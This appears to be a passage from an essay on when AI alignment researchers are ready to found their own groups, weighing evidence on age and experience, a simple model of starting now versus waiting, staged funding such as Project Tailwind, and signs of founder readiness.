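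How much a newcomer must learn depends on the state of the field. Jones and Bruce Weinberg's study of Nobel Prize winners, *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity* (2011), found that the typical age of great achievement varied more between periods than between subjects. In physics, that age was especially low while quantum mechanics was emerging and replacing much of what older physicists knew.

This supports John Wentworth's view of alignment. If researchers still lack the right way of framing the problem, a newcomer has less established theory to learn, and long training in the existing approaches may not help much. But the young physicists of the 1920s weren't independent in the sense that matters here. Werner Heisenberg was 23 and an assistant to Max Born, a professor at Göttingen, when he worked out the first version of quantum mechanics. Born recognized the mathematics in it and helped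 to develop the theory. Heisenberg's youth is a reason to take young researchers' ideas seriously, but it is little evidence about whether they should work alone or manage a staff.

#### Is there a best age for discovery?

Many scientists publish their most cited paper fairly early in their careers. In *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues attribute this to higher output in those years rather than to fading creativity. They found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence of papers they publish. Someone who publishes 40 papers in the first half of a career and 20 in the second therefore has a two in three chance of publishing the most cited one in the first half.

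They also found that scientists differ in how well they turn ideas into highly cited papers, and that this ability changes little over a career. If that is also true of alignment, a funder gains more by choosing the right people than by waiting for them to get older. But they studied people who had kept publishing for many years, nearly all of whom would have had years of training before their first papers, so their results don't show what someone can do after a three-month fellowship.

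Younger scientists seem more willing to try new ideas. Packalen and Bhattacharya, in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* (2019), searched the text of biomedical papers published since 1946 for ideas that were new at the time, and found that papers by younger researchers were more likely to build on them. The papers most likely to use new ideas had a young first author, who usually does most of the work, and a more experienced last author, who usually leads the group. This is a good argument for giving junior researchers freedom inside a group, and it fits the finding that the most successful students of great scientists chose their own topics.

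Studies that use the disruption score are harder to rely on because researchers dispute whether the score favors small teams. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) followed 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years and found that their chance of writing a paper among the most disruptive 5% fell over their careers. The chance fell less for scientists who explored many fields. Late in their careers, these generalists were about as likely to write a disruptive paper as specialists were at the start of theirs. *Beginner's Charm* (2025) found that teams with many beginners tend to produce more disruptive work.

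Both results could be real, but critics doubt that the disruption score measures the ability to do foundational research. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) reexamined a claim that scientists become less disruptive as they age, and concluded that the score may mostly capture something else. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) disputes another part of that claim, that senior researchers' longer careers in the United States have slowed the turnover of ideas. American scientists were citing steadily older work long before the country abolished mandatory retirement in 1994, and British scientists show much the same trend.

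The most relevant evidence may come from machine learning. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) studied scientists during the deep learning revolution, when neural networks displaced many older methods. If long experience were a serious handicap in a fast-changing field, the impact of scientists' work should have fallen noticeably as their careers went on. It fell by only 0.0002 points on a scale of 0 to 100 with each year since their first paper, and scientists with longer careers published more. Some older scientists who struggled to adapt may have stopped publishing and so dropped out of the comparison, but the study gives no reason to think that newcomers had a large advantage.

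### What counts as relevant experience in alignment?

In business, success means sales, growth or a profitable sale of the company, none of which measures the value of research. The business studies are a better guide to the work any founder has to do, such as hiring, budgeting and knowing when to close a failing project, but they offer very little evidence about research taste.

The studies of scientists come closer to measuring research, but they mostly count citations and prizes, which depend on other scientists' opinions. They also concern people who write papers, and the study of scientists' best papers can't show whether those scientists would have run a laboratory well.

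Few people in alignment could meet a strict requirement for experience. A funder in 2026 that insisted on nine years in the field would be choosing from the few dozen people who were working in it in 2017, and most of the good ones are presumably committed to other work. But in the American study of founders, just three years in the same narrow industry was associated with a large advantage. Someone who joined an alignment team in 2022 and stayed now has more experience than that.

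Related experience probably helps too. A machine learning engineer or security researcher who moves into alignment is like a bicycle maker who moved into cars. The comparison is imperfect, because a bicycle maker could drive the finished car to see whether it worked. A security researcher who designs tests of AI models gets similar feedback, but one who works on the theory of aligning a superintelligent system doesn't.

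Age is a poor substitute for any of this. A 45-year-old software manager who took up alignment last spring has management experience but no research experience, while a 27-year-old who has spent four years under a good research lead may have research experience but no management experience. A rule based on age would favor the manager for both jobs. Such a rule would also gain little even if the business figures applied exactly. If 25-year-old founders had a 10% chance of success and 40-year-old founders had 1.3 times that chance, a funder who supported ten of the older founders would get 1.3 successes on average, compared with one from ten of the younger founders.

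## How can a researcher or funder tell whether it is too early?

Whether to start now or wait depends on how much the researcher would improve by waiting, what they would achieve in the meantime, and how long the work will continue to matter. A simple calculation can only illustrate how these trade off, because nobody has measured the numbers for alignment.

Suppose a research group that succeeds produces one unit of value a year, and one that fails produces nothing. A researcher who founds a group now has a chance *p*₀ of success. After *d* years of supervised work, which itself produces *m* units a year, the chance would be *p*₁. If alignment research matters for another *T* years, and *T* is at least as long as *d*, starting now is better when

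*p*₀*T* > *p*₁(*T* − *d*) + *md*

Suppose a researcher who becomes independent now has a 10% chance each year of producing one unit of research, while one who first spends two years under supervision has a 25% chance each year afterward. If the supervised work produces nothing, the two options break even when about 3.3 years are left. With three years left, starting now yields 0.3 units on average and waiting yields 0.25. With four years left, starting now yields 0.4 and waiting yields 0.5.

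If the supervised work produces 0.1 units a year, the break-even point drops to two years, the same length as the wait, so starting now is never better. The job and the new group produce the same amount on average for the first two years, and after that the researcher who waited is ahead. An output of 0.1 is modest for a junior, since it is half of what the average member of a successful group of five contributes. If the other four founding members could also have had jobs for those two years, their lost work also counts against starting now.

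The table keeps the 10%, the 25% and the two years, and changes the other assumptions.

| Supervised work produces | Other assumption | Starting now is better if the work matters for |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | — | Less than 3.3 years |
| 0.05 a year | — | Less than 2.7 years |
| 0.1 a year | — | Never better |
| Nothing | A failed group does 0.05 units of harm a year | Less than 2.7 years |
| Nothing | Founders who start now reach a 20% chance after two years | Less than 6 years |
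| 0.15 a year | Founders who start now reach a 30% chance after two years | More than 4 years |

The harm from failed groups counts more heavily against starting now than against waiting, because unprepared founders fail more often. If a failed group does a ninth as much harm as a successful one does good, a founder with a 10% chance of success does no net good on average. A founder with a 25% chance does net good on average unless the harm is at least a third of the good.

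The last two rows cover Marius Hobbhahn's belief that people learn to lead by leading. In the last row, people learn more as founders than as employees, but a founder falls behind for two years and needs at least two more to catch up. A long future therefore favors starting early, which reverses the usual effect of time. Both rows assume that somebody keeps paying for a struggling group while its leaders learn, as Redwood's funder did. The 30% is probably optimistic, because in venture-backed companies, founders who had failed once did hardly better than first-timers.

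The gain from employment could also be smaller. In the study of American founders, three years of experience in the same industry was associated with an 85% higher chance of great success. If that experience raised an alignment founder's chance from 10% to 18.5%, and the job produced nothing else, waiting three years would be better only if the work would still matter more than 6.5 years from now.

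Someone whom every employer and training program has rejected may learn nothing by waiting, in which case *p*₁ equals *p*₀ and delay only wastes time. The rejections may mean that *p*₀ is low, or just that there were too few places.

### Do short forecasts favor starting now?

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher, roughly a system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI, will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Someone who concludes that human-led research will matter for only one more year can't wait two years to found a group. They have to choose between starting one now and spending that year in a job. If the group has a 10% chance of success, it is the better choice only if the job would produce less than 0.1 units.

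A new group also loses part of its first year to setting up. Coefficient Giving says organizations need calendar time to hire, expand and make plans, and treats this as a reason to give money sooner. That makes sense for existing groups, but it gives a founder who expects one useful year a reason to join one of them instead. If setting up takes six months, the new group's expected output for the year is 0.05 units, a quarter of what an average member of a successful five-person group produces.

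But few people should be certain that only one year is left. Lifland and colleagues themselves call for a pause or a substantial slowdown, which would extend the time available. Suppose a researcher thinks one year and ten years are equally likely, and the job produces nothing. Starting now yields 0.55 units on average, and waiting two years yields 1.0, because the longer future contains most of the years in which a good group could work. Starting now would be better only if a year of research were worth more than ten times as much in the short future as in the long one. Some people may believe something like this, since fewer researchers will have worked on the problem if AI arrives soon, but they need an argument for it beyond a short forecast.

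These averages are more useful to a funder than to a founder. A funder that makes thirty grants, each with a 10% chance of success, can expect about three to succeed. Each founder has a 90% chance of failing and may get only one or two attempts.

The case for starting now also depends heavily on how quickly people recognize failure, and anything that ends bad attempts sooner strengthens it. In the third row of the table, with a job that produces 0.1 units a year, starting now is never better. But if founders can tell within a year that they have failed, and can then take that job, starting now is better whenever the work matters for between one and 3.2 years.

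### Options between a job and full independence

In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn recommends starting with a trial in which two to five people work together for half a year to see whether they get on and can find a good agenda. He thinks a program like MATS is a good place to do this. A trial protects against Redwood's early mistake of hiring before it had a good plan. It costs little, but few people with a secure job or a family to support will take a position that pays for only six months. Six months is also often too short to tell whether a research question was worth asking. The best example of a trial is Timaeus's first grant, which paid for a test that could have come out negative. The test succeeded, but one success doesn't show that trials usually work.

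Disbanding a group after a failed trial may be harder than Hobbhahn suggests. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum essay *When is AI safety research harmful* argued that people who earn a living from an activity can find it very hard to stop, especially if outsiders find the activity difficult to judge, as they do with alignment research. The group and its funder can make stopping easier by agreeing in advance on an end date, the results that would justify continuing, and someone outside the group who will decide.

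A new team inside an existing organization has colleagues and a boss, which addresses both isolation and lack of oversight. The host also handles payroll and most of the other administration that a first-time manager would otherwise face. But the team has to fit the host's priorities. Even under Resolution's federated structure, research directors answer to Geoffrey Irving. A host that changes its strategy can also close a good team. The most encouraging case in alignment is METR, which developed inside the Alignment Research Center before becoming independent. Across American industry, units that firms started internally also tended to grow more than firms founded by former employees, though the parent firms may have kept the best ideas.

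An experienced co-founder makes up for a team's inexperience only in the areas where they have worked themselves. Chris Akin brought Apollo experience of running a growing company, and Daniel Murfet brought Timaeus a research direction. If three researchers add a senior researcher as a fourth member, the team still has nobody who has managed a budget. Experienced people are also scarce, and one who leaves to co-found a group may stop supervising several junior researchers elsewhere. Experienced founders still need oversight, as the case of Nonlinear showed.

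Finding such a person is hard for newcomers, who mostly know other newcomers, so several programs now introduce founders to each other. Catalyze Impact ran a pilot incubator in London in the winter of 2024–25, with mentors, advisers and a network of seed funders. Eleven organizations took part, and some had already raised money when Catalyze announced them. Catalyze called the pilot successful, but the winter of 2027–28 will be a better test, because the organizations will be three years old. All eleven names have been public from the start, so anyone will then be able to count the failures as well as the successes, which isn't possible for the field as a whole.

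The newest of these programs shows how quickly the supply of would-be founders is growing. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) describes a two-week sprint in San Francisco to match co-founders. The organizers decided to launch it a week ahead, before they had designed it. Two days of advertising brought five sign-ups, three of them spam, but emails to selected people then helped fill thirty places, and the organizers had to turn away some good applicants. Two weeks is long enough for people to find out whether they like working together, but not how a partner behaves when a grant falls through or when they disagree about firing someone. One of Coordinal's founders parted from two co-founders in about four months, and it is much better for such splits to happen before an organization has staff.

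#### Legal and financial checks

A fiscal sponsor takes over contracts, payroll and accounts, which are among the things new organizations handle worst. Before founding Apollo, Hobbhahn worried that operations would hold it back. He stopped worrying because good operations staff were looking for work and sponsors such as Rethink Priorities and Effective Ventures offered help. Sponsors usually charge a share of the money they handle, and their rules can slow hiring and spending.

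A fiscal sponsor checks that spending is lawful, which doesn't show whether the research is good or the staff are well treated. It helps employees only if the founders hire them through the sponsor. Nonlinear paid its two traveling staff informally, even though its fiscal sponsor could apparently have employed them. A funder could prevent this by requiring the group to put its first employee on a proper payroll, either its own or its sponsor's.

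An independent board is meant to stop a founder when advice has failed to. It needs enough outside directors to outvote the founders, and staff need a way to reach those directors without going through their boss. Founders give up some control, and directors may not be paid for their time. Cautious outsiders may also end an unusual project that would have worked.

There is little evidence for boards in alignment, and most of it concerns weak boards that can advise but don't intervene. Redwood's board included Holden Karnofsky, whose warnings didn't stop the hiring. Apollo reserves a minority of its board seats for independent directors. A case in which a small alignment group's board overruled its founders and turned out to be right would be better evidence, but such a dispute would probably stay private.

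### Project Tailwind

Funding in stages lets a funder see that a group is failing and stop paying for it. Suppose one group in ten will succeed, and each needs $10 million. A funder that pays ten groups in full spends $100 million per success. It could instead give each group $1 million at first, and the other $9 million only to those that then look promising. If the funder recognizes 70% of the good groups and continues funding two of the nine bad ones, it spends about $49 million per success. But it also stops funding 30% of the good groups.

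Coefficient Giving has built stages like these into Project Tailwind, which it launched in September 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* describes this as a search for "philanthropic founders", who would rather solve a big problem than make a big profit. The funder's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three sizes of grant.

| Stage | Amount | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | 9 to 18 months | Develop an idea, build a team and test the approach |
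| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | 18 to 36 months | Launch and expand an organization |
| Scale | $20 million to over $200 million | — | Expand a proven organization, or start one with an exceptional team |

The starter package that Hobbhahn asked for in 2023 would cost $500,000 to $1.5 million for five people for a year, which is well within the pre-seed stage. Redwood's first $10 million would be a seed grant. A group like Redwood in 2021 might now receive $2 million first, which would keep it from hiring as many people as Redwood did. A smaller first grant might also have ended Redwood, since its results after 18 months were still poor.

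A team with a strong enough record can start at the highest stage, so in practice the stages mainly restrain the founders Coefficient Giving trusts least.

They can also move up quickly. A group that has tested a few ideas and is making progress on one may apply for a seed grant within three months. This saves good founders from waiting, but early promise misled Redwood's leaders into expanding. Three months of progress is more convincing for a monitoring tool that people have started using than for a theory of how AI systems form goals. A funder could let both kinds of group apply early but ask the one with the theory to have an outside critic examine its result.

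Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) for new funds in global health uses a similar two-track system. Coefficient Giving expects to make at least ten pre-seed grants and at least three larger ones. Applicants can enter either track directly, so those numbers don't show how many groups will move from a pre-seed grant to a larger one. Publishing that figure for Tailwind would be very useful once enough pre-seed grants have ended, because it would help an engineer who is thinking of leaving a job judge how secure the new one is.

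People who aren't ready for $200,000 can start with less. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest whose figures are often best guesses, counts 234 grants from Manifund in 2025 worth about $6 million, an average of roughly $26,000. The bulletin also reports that the training organization BlueDot Impact began making quick grants to individuals and new projects in 2026. A grant of around $26,000 can pay for someone to test an idea for a few months without having to start an organization.

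#### Whom it wants

Coefficient Giving looks for founders who are ambitious, move quickly, put impact first and can build excellent teams. It is particularly interested in people with any one of several strengths, including technical ability, machine learning research expertise, experience building security-critical systems, experience founding or expanding organizations, very good communication, and a record of spotting talent. A 25-year-old could easily have one of these. The list doesn't include experience supervising researchers, although Redwood's leaders say they struggled with supervision.

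Coefficient Giving also advises some people against founding an organization. It says those who can't give the work a lot of time over several years should find a role on an important team instead. Others may have a good idea that fits better inside an existing organization that already has the expertise, relationships or access to something scarce. Coefficient Giving strongly recommends that founders talk to people who may already be working on their problem, and suggests using a pre-seed grant to do so. If founders decide that a new team at an existing organization makes more sense, they can ask for money for that.

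This is good advice, and it is unusually sensible to pay people to find out that they shouldn't found anything. But neither warning is about inexperience, so a newcomer with plenty of time and an idea nobody else is pursuing could read both and conclude that they are ready.

The selection process will have to catch people who aren't ready to be independent. Coefficient Giving's *We want the world's top talent at the helm* invites people with a strong track record to express interest, and says the best candidates may go straight to a short pitch meeting, followed by a quick decision. The funder expects to find many of its most promising leads through talent scouts, events, its own contacts and referrals, and it offers a bounty for successful referrals. A referral from someone who has worked with the founder is better evidence than a form, but referrals also favor people who are already well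 connected, and a bounty gives the referrer a reason to praise the founder too highly. A pitch meeting mostly tests how well someone explains a plan, and can't show how long they would take to abandon it if it weren't working.

### Signs of readiness

The most useful evidence is work the person has already done without close direction. A funder can look for a project whose question the researcher chose and whose result somebody else used. A project the researcher gave up is almost as informative. Redwood and Apollo both lost time to projects that were too big, so a candidate who stopped one after three weeks and can explain why has shown a skill that a list of papers doesn't show. Notes written at the time are better evidence than an interview, because anybody can tell a sensible story afterward.

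It is hard to know whose judgment produced a recent fellow's results. A paper may be excellent because the mentor chose the question and stopped bad experiments. A funder can ask the mentor which decisions were the fellow's, and whether the fellow ever disagreed and turned out to be right. Researchers can ask their mentors the same questions before they apply for anything, and could also ask whether the mentor would join the new group or advise a good friend to join.

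The best people to ask about a candidate's management are those the candidate has supervised. A candidate who has supervised two juniors for six months will have had to give bad news, notice that one of them was stuck, and find time for both during a deadline. Those juniors can say how that went and whether they would work for the candidate again. Supervising two people is still much easier than running an organization of eight. Former staff may hold back if they depend on the candidate for a reference, so a funder should choose some of them itself and speak to them in confidence.

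A founder of an alignment group also needs an independent view of the problem. In a reply to *AI safety undervalues founders*, Oliver Habryka argued that because safety organizations have no market to correct them, their leaders need their own strategic map and a way to check their progress against it. He wants founders to demonstrate this by writing in public, or by working for a substantial period under someone who has. Ryan Kidd agreed that founders should develop their ideas with others, but didn't think they had to do original research or write forum posts, though he said founders of research organizations should often be leading papers.

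Public writing lets strangers check someone's reasoning, which helps people without connections, but it also favors those who write fluently in the style funders are used to. Habryka thinks the best organizations came from people who wrote a lot and built up a good understanding of the problem, but he says even this "isn't a great predictor" and that he doesn't know what is. Another reader said the criteria for good strategic thinking seemed fuzzy and asked how to recognize it, but nobody in that exchange offered a test.

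Another sign that a founder is ready is that capable people are willing to join, especially if they would give up good jobs. Recruits usually know the founder better than a funder does, and have more to lose. Hobbhahn believes that many people who would never start an organization would quickly join one if somebody else committed to it. However, Conjecture had no trouble recruiting more than twenty people, and a confident founder can attract staff to a bad plan.

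Any sign becomes less reliable once applicants know that funders look for it. Habryka argues that people who feel shut out will start working against the selection process, which makes almost every way of judging talent noisier. Kidd replied that MATS had raised its standards for four years without much pressure from those it rejected. Even without such pressure, applicants who want to do well will write blog posts, find juniors to supervise and learn to talk about a project they abandoned. Only some of those who look better as a result will have become better researchers.

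Even a genuine sign of readiness leaves a lot of doubt. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are ready, and 80% of those who are ready show the sign, as do 30% of those who aren't. Then 40 applicants show the sign, but only 16 of them are ready. Four of the 60 who don't show it are also ready. A funder that gave seed grants to everyone with the sign would mostly fund people who weren't ready, so the sign is a much better reason to offer someone a six-month trial than to pay for a staff of eight.
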